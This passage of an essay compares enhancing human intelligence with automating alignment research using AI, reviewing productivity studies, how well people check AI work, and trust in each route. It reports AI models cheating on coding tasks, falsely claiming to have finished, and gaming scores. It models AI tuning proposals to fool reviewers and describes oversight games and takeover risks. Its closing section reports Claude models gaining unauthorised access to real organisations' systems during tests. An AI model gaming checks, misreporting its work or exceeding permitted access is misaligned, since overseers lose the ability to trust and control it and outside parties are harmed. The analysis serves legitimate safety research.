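Controlled trials could replace some of these assumptions with measurements. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active work to make an AI training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The gain over working without AI could be larger, since both groups had AI. But the script's running time was another automatic score, so the trial is better evidence about the speed of experiments than about the speed of a whole project.

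## Do AI tools narrow or widen gaps between researchers?

The value of enhancement depends partly on how much AI helps people of different ability. Once everyone has AI, a more able researcher adds less if AI substitutes for ability and more if AI multiplies it. Studies of support workers, consultants, business owners and programmers have found both patterns, and the kind of work seems to explain much of the difference.

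### A floor and a multiplier

Suppose one researcher produces 1 unit of useful work a month, and a more able one produces 3. AI could act as a floor, letting anyone get 2.5 units by accepting its output, so that only people who can produce more than 2.5 would benefit from their own ability. Or AI could act as a multiplier, doubling what each person produces.

| | Ability 1 | Ability 3 | Difference |
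|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| AI floor of 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| AI doubles output | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Without AI, raising someone's ability from 1 to 3 adds 2 units a month. With the floor it adds half a unit, and with the multiplier it adds 4.

Doubling both researchers' output leaves the ratio between them at 3 to 1, so the gap is unchanged in percentage terms. But someone deciding whether to pay for enhancement wants to know how much extra research it would produce, which is the difference between the two outputs. That difference can grow even when AI shrinks the ratio.

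### Support desks, office writing and consulting

Early studies mostly found that chatbots helped weaker workers most, narrowing gaps. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an assistant, built on GPT-3, that suggested replies. Agents could send, edit or ignore these suggestions. On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour.

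Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked the agents by their earlier speed, success rate and customer ratings. The bottom fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour with the assistant. The top fifth showed no significant gain in speed, and their success rate and customer ratings fell slightly. The company didn't assign the assistant at random, and people who have just had a bad month tend to recover anyway, but the researchers checked for that kind of recovery and found no strong sign of it.

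They suggest that the assistant passed on the best agents' habits to everyone else. The best agents had little to learn from their own methods, and the suggestions may have distracted them or tempted them to send an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a paper on a customer service field experiment at Alibaba, also reports signs that AI can disrupt how top performers work.

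Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, asked 444 professionals to write two short work documents each, such as a press release or a delicate email, and let a random half use ChatGPT for the second. In the group without ChatGPT, people whose grades differed by one point on the first document differed by about half a point on the second, compared with a quarter of a point in the group with ChatGPT.

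ChatGPT's raw output was roughly the minimum quality, because 68% of the people given ChatGPT said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Graders also gave their work no higher marks than ChatGPT's raw output. ChatGPT narrowed the gap in quality, but people with high grades on the first document kept their grades and finished much sooner, so they could still produce more.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 758 management consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more, worked 25.1% faster and did better work. Consultants who had scored below average on an earlier task improved by 43%, compared with 17% for those above average.

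The experiment also included a task that the researchers chose because GPT-4 couldn't do it well. Consultants who used GPT-4 on this task were 19% less likely to get the right answer than those without AI. The floor model doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that people accept the AI's answer only when it is better than their own, and these consultants evidently couldn't always tell. The 19% figure is an average, so it doesn't show whether the strongest consultants were better at spotting GPT-4's mistake.

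### Choosing which advice to follow

Running a business involves more open-ended choices than answering a customer's question. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, a random group of whom got access to a business adviser built on GPT-4.

In their published results, Otis and colleagues found no clear average effect of an AI adviser on entrepreneurs' revenue and profits. But entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have done more than 15% better. The two groups differed in which advice they chose to follow, but didn't seem to differ in what they asked or what the AI told them.

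This is the best evidence here that AI tools widen gaps, and a researcher with a long list of AI-generated ideas faces a similar choice. But it is only one experiment, with an old model. The figures for strong and weak entrepreneurs are less certain because they come from splitting the sample. A newer model might also give bad advice less often, so weak entrepreneurs would have fewer chances to choose badly.

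### Programmers

Programming is closer to alignment research than customer support is, because running experiments involves so much coding. Early results were inconsistent. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Engineers who normally spent more hours a day on code were faster with AI.

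*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported the opposite for 16 highly experienced programmers. They listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers believed it had made them 20% faster. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.

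The AI's skill level seems to have been too low to help experts. But the trial had no group of less experienced people for comparison, and the projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code, were unusually difficult for AI.

The result is also out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task times by 18% for ten of the original programmers and by 4% for 47 new ones, though both uncertainty ranges included no effect. The true gains were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

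A much larger study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), compared programmers at different levels of seniority. It followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The researchers counted each developer's pull requests (proposed changes to the code) before and after the developer adopted AI, and used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to estimate how output would have changed anyway.

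Adopting AI raised output by about 27% for engineers below senior level, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for the staff engineers above them. The differences between these levels weren't statistically significant, so AI seems to have multiplied output by roughly the same factor at each level. Managers gained the most, at 86%, probably because many had written little code before. Among engineers, the age of the code mattered more than seniority. Developers gained 44% in codebases created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The slowdown in the 2025 trial may therefore have had more to do with old, complicated code than with the programmers' skill.

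Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, appear to find that AI tools greatly narrow the gap between developers. They studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, matching people who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. After adopting agents that work alongside a programmer, the least active quarter of developers increased their commits (saved sets of code changes) by 217%, while the most active quarter increased theirs by 62%.

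The absolute difference in output still grew. The least active group made about 0.4 commits a week before, so a 217% increase added roughly 0.9. The most active group made about 20.7, so a 62% increase added roughly 12.8. Activity is also a poor measure of ability, since an excellent programmer may contribute to public projects only at weekends.

This may partly explain an apparent conflict with *Who is using AI to code?*, in which Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues analysed more than 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that less experienced programmers used AI the most, but experienced ones got the productivity gains. Experience, seniority and activity differ from one another and from intelligence.

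To compare the studies, the table applies their percentage effects to the two researchers with abilities 1 and 3. For the software company, it uses He and colleagues' main estimate, an average gain of 46%, as if the gain were the same at every level.

| Study | Ability 1 becomes | Ability 3 becomes | Difference (2 without AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, customer support | 1.36 | 3.00 | 1.64 |
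| Dell’Acqua and colleagues, tasks that suited AI | 1.43 | 3.51 | 2.08 |
| Otis and colleagues, running a business | 0.90 | 3.45 | 2.55 |
| He and colleagues, software company | 1.46 | 4.38 | 2.92 |

These are only illustrations, because the studies measured different kinds of output and their groups didn't differ by a factor of three. But they show that AI can help weaker workers more without making ability less valuable. With the consultants' gains, the ratio of stronger to weaker workers' output falls from 3 to about 2.5, but the absolute difference grows slightly.

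### Evidence on scientists

The best-known evidence that AI widened gaps among scientists turned out to be unreliable. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, posted a paper on AI in materials science, which people cited to show that the best scientists gained the most. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* records that the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service both referred to it.

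MIT then announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", and it asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who were thanked in the paper, said that nobody should rely on its findings. This removes a piece of evidence that AI tools widen gaps between researchers, but it doesn't show that they narrow them.

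In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers, including researchers, estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the programmers in the 2025 trial had misjudged their own speed. These figures are averages of people's own estimates, so they don't show whether the most able researchers gained more.

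The ability that matters might also be skill in using AI. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), a study of AI in education, calls this "AI Interaction Competence". It includes stating a goal clearly, interpreting uncertain answers and improving them over several attempts. Training and some structure for the task made people's results more even without lowering the average. If the same is true of research, a short course might close some of the gap that looks like a difference in talent, at far less cost than enhancement.

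He and colleagues found large differences that might partly reflect this skill. The heaviest users of AI roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. But productive people may have had more work to give the AI, so heavy use could be a result of high output as well as a cause.

### How much carries over to alignment research?

The coding results probably carry over fairly well to running experiments. If AI can write and test the code, being a brilliant programmer becomes less of an advantage.

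Evidence from customer support applies less well to the harder parts of research. Support workers deal with many problems that a colleague has already solved, so an AI can learn the solution and pass it on, but nobody has yet solved the central problems of alignment. Even in customer support, the assistant sometimes gave no suggestion on topics with too little training data. A support worker also learns quickly whether a customer is satisfied, whereas an alignment researcher might not find out for years that a method fails in more capable models.

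Choosing a problem or judging a result is more like the entrepreneurs' task of deciding which advice to follow. Suppose AI lets researchers test 120 ideas a year instead of 12. If 10% of one researcher's ideas are good and 30% of another's are, the gap between them grows from 2.4 good ideas a year to 24. AI multiplies the gap here because it speeds up work on good and bad ideas equally.

The result changes if a computer can score every attempt, as in Anthropic's experiments. When AI can easily test every plausible idea, a researcher with poor judgement finds the same best idea as one with excellent judgement. So AI is likely to narrow the gaps between researchers on problems with a reliable score, and to widen them where people have to decide what to try and whether it worked.

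Demirer and colleagues provide some evidence that the parts left to humans can become a bottleneck. The full set of AI tools raised commits by 180% but software releases by only 30%. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for that effort. If both count equally (an invented assumption), then

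output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of code and H is effective human effort. The exponent comes from 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. When A is 1, doubling H raises output from 1 to 1.21. When AI has raised A to 10, doubling H raises output from 1.26 to 2.51. If a more able person's hour counts as more effective effort, greater ability is worth much more in the second case.

This supports the earlier estimate that better researchers make a bigger difference to a project once AI has sped up its experiments. But the 0.25 figure comes from software, where the human work includes routine reviewing and managing releases. Hiring more people might fix that bottleneck as well as hiring smarter people would, but it would help much less if the bottleneck were an idea or a judgement that only a few people could supply.

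None of these studies included people with the abilities that enhancement is meant to produce. Even the top fifth of support workers are not 30 to 50 IQ points above their colleagues. The studies also don't measure originality over several years. They can show which kinds of work AI makes easier, but not how much an exceptionally able alignment researcher would gain from it.

### When agents work alone

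Once AI agents carry out whole projects, a researcher mostly chooses the agents' goals and decides whether to believe their results. One person could direct hundreds of agents, so slightly better direction could affect a great deal of work. A laboratory could also give most of its agents to its few best researchers. One exceptional researcher would then be extremely valuable, but a hundredth would add much less, which weakens the case for producing a large generation of them.

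It isn't yet clear how much good human direction helps AI agents. In Anthropic's experiments, giving agents different starting points helped on one problem, while ideas from human researchers made little difference on others. In both cases, though, automatic scoring reduced the need for human judgement.

In the GitHub data, commits by agents working alone equalled 105% of the previous output of the least active quarter of programmers, but only 7% for the most active quarter. That was roughly 0.3 extra commits a week for the least active quarter and 1.4 for the most active. Humans still had to review the agents' proposed changes before accepting them.

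People may not use their judgement even when it has become more valuable. At the software company, AI eventually wrote about 90% of proposed changes, and the number of changes per reviewer doubled. The share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, so the company may have lost little. But a subtle mistake in alignment research might not show up for years, and an able reviewer would add almost nothing if they only had time to approve work without examining it.

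Extra human ability could therefore become more valuable as AI takes over experiments, then lose its value quickly if AI also learns to choose problems and judge results. If AI ensured an output of at least 3.5, the researchers with abilities 1 and 3 would both produce 3.5, and raising the first researcher's ability to 3 would add nothing.

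## Could enhanced humans check AI-produced alignment research?

The two routes could be combined, with AI systems producing the research and unusually able people judging it. These people would need to recognise good work, but they wouldn't need to work as fast as the AI or think of the same ideas. The plan makes sense if checking research is easier than producing it and more intelligent people are better at checking.

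### When is checking easier than producing?

Mathematical proofs are the easiest to check, since a computer can verify a formal proof however long it took to find. Experiments are nearly as easy, because a second team can repeat a training run even if it couldn't have invented the method. But people still have to decide whether the result answers the real question. A proof that an AI system is honest would be of little use if the proof's definition of honesty allowed misleading statements that are technically true.

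Carlsmith, in his essay on automating alignment research, sorts research by how people can evaluate it:

| Kind of work | Example in alignment | How people find out whether it's right |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a number | Improving the score in weak-to-strong supervision | Read the score |
| Ordinary science | Finding out whether a classifier detects falsehood or odd wording | Run more experiments |
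| Conceptual research | Predicting whether a much more capable AI would deceive its developers | Think and argue |

He thinks people have a good record of judging ordinary science, but a much weaker one in fields such as philosophy and futurism, where disagreements can last indefinitely. The difficulty comes from having to rely on an idea before anyone can test it, not from abstraction itself. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions.

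Carlsmith would therefore automate the empirical work first. AI systems could run huge numbers of experiments on how to check research, and people could then apply the best methods to conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that this would be enough to build a trustworthy AI as good at alignment research as the best humans, without relying on any major conceptual advance that nobody could test.

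One critic replied that ordinary science already depends on conceptual judgement. The critic had found two figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb a chemical messenger, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would just confirm both figures. The critic thought one experiment rested on a false assumption and had measured something else. Carlsmith answered that once someone suggests such an explanation, people can probably test it. The critic agreed that people can usually confirm a flaw once an AI points it out, but said they can't confirm an AI's report that nothing is missing.

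That is a serious problem for the plan, because a checker's most important judgment is that the work has no serious flaw. Although confirming a known mistake may take little ability, being justifiably confident that there are no others can take as much understanding as doing the research.

In most fields, mistakes that reviewers miss are found later. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the aether, an idea physicists abandoned after experiments and special relativity. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that alignment can't rely on later correction. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, people may deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the mistake.

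### What would a better reviewer be worth?

Suppose AI systems produce 100 proposals, of which 10 are sound. A reviewer who accepts 90% of sound proposals and 20% of unsound ones will pass 9 sound proposals and 18 unsound ones, so only a third of the accepted proposals are sound. If a better reviewer accepts only 2% of unsound proposals, an average of 1.8 will pass, and the sound share will rise to 83% (9/10.8). Accepting every sound proposal while still accepting 20% of unsound ones would raise the share only to 36% (10/28).

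These figures assume that nobody selected the proposals for persuasiveness. But developers often train AI systems on human approval, which rewards both good work and mistakes that people don't notice. This can happen even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Models already misreport their work in tests where success is impossible or very hard. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites one test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and another in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of attempts that it had finished.

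An AI that can predict a reviewer's verdict could use persuasion to get more unsound proposals approved. Suppose it writes ten versions of every proposal and submits the most convincing one. If each version of an unsound proposal has an independent 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Nearly all sound proposals would pass too.

| Versions the AI tries | Share of accepted proposals that are sound, if the reviewer accepts 20% of unsound versions | The same share, if the reviewer accepts 2% |
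|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 83% |
| 10 | 11% | 38% |
| 100 | 10% | 11% |

The better reviewer is still much more useful with ten versions, but with a hundred, neither reviewer does much better than accepting everything. The decline would probably be slower in practice, because different versions of a proposal would often share a flaw that the reviewer could spot. But a reviewer's accuracy on ordinary research could be a poor guide to their accuracy on research an AI has optimised for approval.

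AI systems also make mistakes that people rarely make. For example, an agent might store a test for deceptive behaviour in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. A reviewer who has spent years finding human mistakes might not look for this. Experience with AI systems might help reviewers catch such mistakes more than extra intelligence would.

### Does ability improve checking?

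The most direct evidence comes from AI judges, because researchers can give the same task to models of very different ability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studied four games in which one model tried to get past another's supervision. It used Elo ratings, a chess system in which a player 400 points ahead should win about 91% of the time.

In the debate game, two models argued for opposite answers and a third judged between them. More capable judges usually did better, while more capable debaters were no better at fooling the judge. This is encouraging for enhanced checkers, though the judge's ability made little difference on one of the four question sets.

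In another game, one model hid harmful behaviour in a computer program and another inspected the code. Extra ability helped the models writing the code much more than it helped the inspectors, but only because stronger models were more likely to write a program that worked. They weren't better at hiding the harmful behaviour.

Engels and colleagues then calculated the chance of successfully supervising a system rated 400 points higher, using a chain of intermediate supervisors where that helped. The chance was 52% in debate and 9% to 14% in the other three games, and it was lower for even stronger systems. So a more able supervisor can help, but how much depends heavily on the task.

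Studies of people working with AI also suggest that ability matters. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse. If this holds for research, checkers will be useful only while they can notice something the AI misses.

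That advantage may come from knowledge as much as intelligence. An earlier experiment found that people using a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found signs that people had answered the questions they knew and otherwise trusted the model. On factual questions, those who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right, though this may be because people talked for longer about harder questions. A specialist could supply missing knowledge without being enhanced, but the advantage would shrink as models learned more.

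Recchia and colleagues also asked people without specialist knowledge to check answers from GPT-4 by researching them online. The participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. More intelligent people might search more skilfully, but they might also find better reasons to believe what they already thought. This evidence doesn't show how much a gain of 30 to 50 IQ points would reduce false acceptances, and nobody has shown that enhancement would achieve the tenfold reduction in the example, from 20% to 2%.

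### Would smarter people know when they were right?

Yudkowsky and Soares want people who make fewer errors and, unlike the alchemists, can tell when they really know something. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they suggest that people somewhat beyond Einstein's level might notice when they were rationalising or favouring evidence that suited them. Such people would still make plenty of mistakes but wouldn't be systematically overconfident in new fields.

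Another page of *If Anyone Builds It* argues that the alignment field hasn't shown it can tell good plans from bad ones, even though nobody is trying to fool it and people have years to think. In an example Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky said that the effective altruism movement had spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, a more optimistic alignment researcher. Yudkowsky doubts that people who can't settle a dispute between two honest humans could judge the arguments of an AI that might be lying.

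Yudkowsky and Christiano are both exceptionally able and have thought about alignment for many years, yet they still disagree, so at least one of them must be badly wrong about something important. Their disagreement is good evidence that reviewing alignment ideas is hard, but it also counts against the hope that intelligence is enough to do it well.

Even brilliant researchers can be confidently wrong. In 1936, Einstein submitted a paper arguing that gravitational waves don't exist. A referee, the physicist Howard Robertson, found an error, and Einstein angrily withdrew the paper from the journal. He later changed his conclusion. Einstein had missed the error despite his brilliance, but another expert didn't need to be as brilliant to find it. This supports having able people check research, but it doesn't show that they would reliably know when they were right.

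Once enhanced people existed, researchers could test whether they had this kind of self-knowledge by asking them to predict the results of finished research they hadn't seen. If someone was 90% sure of each of 200 predictions, about 180 should be correct. However, a good record on questions with known answers might not carry over to questions about a superintelligence that nobody has built.

### How long would the advantage last?

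A gain of 30 to 50 IQ points would produce better checkers than today's best only in people who already had exceptional ability, and even that might not be enough. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a higher goal of seven standard deviations because he expects safe AI to depend on answers to philosophical problems that the current population couldn't solve within a few decades.

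Enhancement would also be a fixed gain, while AI systems keep improving. Under the Elo system, a checker's chance of winning against an AI is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − C)/400))

where C is the checker's rating and A is the AI's. Suppose enhanced checkers start 200 points ahead and AI gains 100 points a year (both invented figures). The checkers would succeed 76% of the time at first, 50% after two years and 24% after four. Starting another 100 points ahead would give them only one more year.

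The advantage could last much longer on tasks like the debate game, where more capable debaters didn't fool judges more often. It would matter less for formal proofs, because a computer can check them however capable their author is. It would probably disappear soonest for conceptual work, where an AI might base an argument on unfamiliar concepts, or on patterns in more data than anyone could read, and even enhanced people might be unable to follow it.

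### How many checkers would the work need?

Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents working in parallel could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours. Suppose 1,000 agents each complete one proposal a week, and a careful review takes 20 hours. Reviewing a year's 52,000 proposals would take about a million hours, or nearly 580 people working 1,800 hours each. If automatic screening rejected 95% of the proposals, 29 people could review the rest. But the proposals that passed would include those with flaws the screening couldn't detect, so reviewing them would be unusually difficult.

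Able people could contribute more by designing evaluations than by reading papers. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't easily game. One good evaluation can check thousands of methods, so a few excellent designers might be enough. But a flawed evaluation would mislead all the researchers who relied on it.

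Some reviewing is also hard to divide among many people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of ten papers that all provide evidence that a new AI isn't pursuing a hidden goal. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 1 in 10 million. If the papers all depend on the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false, that chance is at least 20%.

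Ten people who each reviewed one paper might not notice an assumption that all the papers share. Someone would have to understand the whole collection to recognise it, and one exceptional reviewer might do this better than many competent ones. AI could help by condensing a large body of research into a few new papers, though these would need checking too.

A large group of similar reviewers may also share blind spots. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied panels of judges who discussed their answers. When the panel members were similar, those in the minority abandoned correct answers more often than incorrect ones. In diverse panels, they abandoned incorrect answers more often. This could be a problem for plans such as Wei Dai's 100,000 clones, who would have the same genes and might have similar training.

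### Could ordinary experts do the job with AI help?

Scalable oversight covers methods that help people judge AI work they couldn't judge unaided. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues call it "amplified oversight" in *Human AI Complementarity*. Such methods are available now, whereas children conceived with a strong enhancement method wouldn't reach 25 before 2057.

Carro and colleagues tested debate on people without specialist knowledge, using ten little-known scientific and technological topics. Participants chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. A comparison group questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, and their accuracy stayed at around 50%. The best method for groups was a weighted vote, at 65% accuracy.

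These are real improvements, but 58% is far from reliable when guessing would be right half the time. The experiment was deliberately difficult, since about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. When weaker AI models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that could be due to chance.

An AI critic may be a simpler form of help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested weaker models as judges of stronger models' solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles. Adding a critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of the five pairings and had no effect in the other two. A single critique gave most of the benefit.

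The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. So a more able human judge would need a better critic, but might also be more likely to check its claims. If a critic cut false acceptances from 20% to 10% in the earlier example, half the accepted proposals would be sound instead of a third, still well below the hoped-for 83%. Elasky and colleagues showed the benefit only for AI judges on problems with definite answers.

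AI reviewers are less reliable for whole research papers. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) finds that AI systems are better at producing research than at verifying it, and that their reviews often miss decisive flaws in a paper's methods. *FARS* (2026), which describes an automated research system, says that current AI reviewers aren't designed to detect invented citations or code that doesn't match the method in the paper, so the project hired human experts and compared each paper with the files behind it.

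Software can still help people decide where to look. *Science or Slop?* (2026) compared 390 AI-generated papers with human papers accepted at top venues on the same problems. Measures of how well the reasoning fits together across a paper identified the AI-generated one in up to 90.5% of pairs. A break in the reasoning is a good place for a human reviewer to start, although recognising AI-generated work isn't the same as recognising unsound work.

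Researchers could test the case for enhanced checkers without enhancing anyone. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes an experiment in which one team uses an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another tries to find them with AI help. Researchers could run it with two groups of checkers whose IQs differ by 30 points, giving both the same training, time and tools. The case for enhanced checkers would be stronger if the higher-IQ group missed far fewer errors. If it missed nearly as many, it would be better to invest in improving the tools ordinary experts use.

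## Are enhanced people or AI researchers more trustworthy?

A researcher who is good at finding flaws in alignment work might still choose to hide one. Trusting researchers requires reason to think that they want the project to succeed, that someone would notice if they didn't, and that they wouldn't all fail in the same way. Enhanced people's motives are easier to trust because they are human, but AI systems are easier to test because people can run the same model thousands of times.

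### The "pre-aligned" argument

Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that humans come "pre-aligned" in a way that AIs don't. Enhanced people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. The smartest people alive share other people's basic social motives, so modestly smarter people probably would too, and others could still understand them. An AI trained to sound human might think very differently and want very different things. Enhanced researchers would only need to be smart enough to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence. They wouldn't have to become superintelligent, so they wouldn't have to keep their values intact while their minds grew enormously.

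People also have long experience of judging one another. An employer can ask about someone's conduct over the past twenty years, and can recognise vanity or resentment from having felt them. People designed courts, audits and elections using what they knew about human temptations, without AI in mind.

Enhanced people would still have human brains, which is good evidence that they would want recognisable things but much weaker evidence that they would be good. Dictators have human brains too, and ambition and loyalty to one's own group are as human as kindness. Shared biology mainly makes very strange motives less likely, which is still valuable because very few people want everyone dead, whereas an AI's goals might leave no place for people.

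In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) argues that future AI systems will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person. He considers current models much nicer, more patient and more honest than people. Developers can choose training data that encourages ethical behaviour, while evolution left humans partly selfish. But he warns that training AI for economic output could work against human values.

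Even if he is right about the average, the worst cases may matter more. The discussion of *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* suggests that human values may vary fairly little, while an AI's values are highly uncertain. Suppose, using invented figures, that the average person scores 0 for good values, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the best guess for an AI is 1, with a standard deviation of 3. The AI looks better on average, but on a normal curve the worst 1% of cases average about 2.67 standard deviations below the mean, which is −2.7 for the person and −7.0 for the AI. Good tests could narrow the uncertainty about a particular AI, which would weaken the "pre-aligned" argument.

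### What enhancement could change

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen deliberately looks for reasons why enhancement might make AI more dangerous. He says many of them, as presented, don't match his beliefs, though some give him real pause. They are possibilities to investigate, and he offers little data for or against them.

People selected for IQ might become more capable without becoming wiser. Benson-Tilsen compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. A commenter added that millions of people have IQs above 145, yet almost none work on the risks of AI, which suggests that intelligence does little to improve strategic judgement. That inference is weak, because some of those people may have considered the risks and disagreed, or preferred another career.

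A more specific danger is that enhanced people become overconfident. People who are always the smartest in the room may stop listening to advice and trust themselves too much about when it is acceptable to break a rule. The first families to use enhancement might also be unusually willing to ignore objections and norms, and push their children to serve the parents' causes. Some children might become selfish or reckless if they were persecuted for being enhanced.

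Benson-Tilsen also suggests that society would be worse at detecting when very unusual people were mistaken, overconfident or lying. This would weaken the "pre-aligned" argument, which relies on people's ability to read one another. The problem should be fairly small if enhancement raises an average person to a level many people already reach, but it would be much larger if enhancement takes someone far beyond any living person.

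Selecting or editing genes for intelligence could also shift personality, because many genes affect several traits. Suppose a polygenic score for intelligence correlates at −0.05 with compassion, an invented figure (the true one could be positive). Choosing the best of ten embryos raises the score by about 1.1 standard deviations, so it would lower compassion by about 0.05 standard deviations, too little to notice. Raising the score by ten standard deviations would lower compassion by half a standard deviation, if the relationship stayed linear. About 6.7% of people enhanced that much would then be as uncompassionate as today's bottom 2.3%. Good results from ordinary embryo selection therefore couldn't show that a much stronger method was safe.

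### Could a small group seize power?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people could reasonably worry that enhanced researchers might seize power. Any group that builds a superintelligence would face unusual temptations, and its members' interests might differ from those of the people they worked for. They think these problems are manageable if the researchers are visibly altruistic from the start, if their intelligence rises slowly, and if they work in a well-designed institution with good incentives.

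Requiring visible altruism makes sense for adults, who have a record to examine, but the most promising methods act before birth, when there is no character to assess. An institution could instead hire only enhanced people who grew up to be altruistic, but it wouldn't control the others. Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, because limiting it to morally good people seems largely infeasible and ethically fraught. Anyone who wanted power would also have a reason to appear altruistic, and a very intelligent person might do so convincingly.

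Enhancing people in modest steps would let others look for problems before going further. But if the changes were made before birth, it would take about two decades per step to see how each group behaved as adults.

Institutions could reduce the risk of abuse further by requiring several people to cooperate on any dangerous action. Suppose 1% of candidates would abuse control of a superintelligence if they could, and that careful screening misses them. In a group of 20 people who could each act alone, the chance that at least one would abuse it is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If three people had to cooperate, the chance that the group contained at least three willing people would be about 0.1%.

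This calculation assumes that people turn bad independently. Benson-Tilsen worries that the first enhanced people might form a close community whose members copy one another's views and do less to check one another's flaws. They might all persuade themselves that they should be in charge. An institution would therefore do better to include both ordinary people with real power to refuse and enhanced people from different backgrounds.

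The AI route also carries a risk that people will seize power, because someone has to control the AI. Davidson points out that a person who took over the world with AI's help would probably be more narcissistic, manipulative or callous than average. Enhancement might make human conspirators more capable, but unenhanced people with a sufficiently powerful AI could also attempt a takeover.

### What the 2026 incidents revealed about motive

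In July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reported that the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt by the models to conceal their actions. The research agents that gamed their scores also pursued an assigned goal by unacceptable means.

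The models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the incident with added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that it was affecting real systems, but that may have been luck, because it continued in most re-runs.

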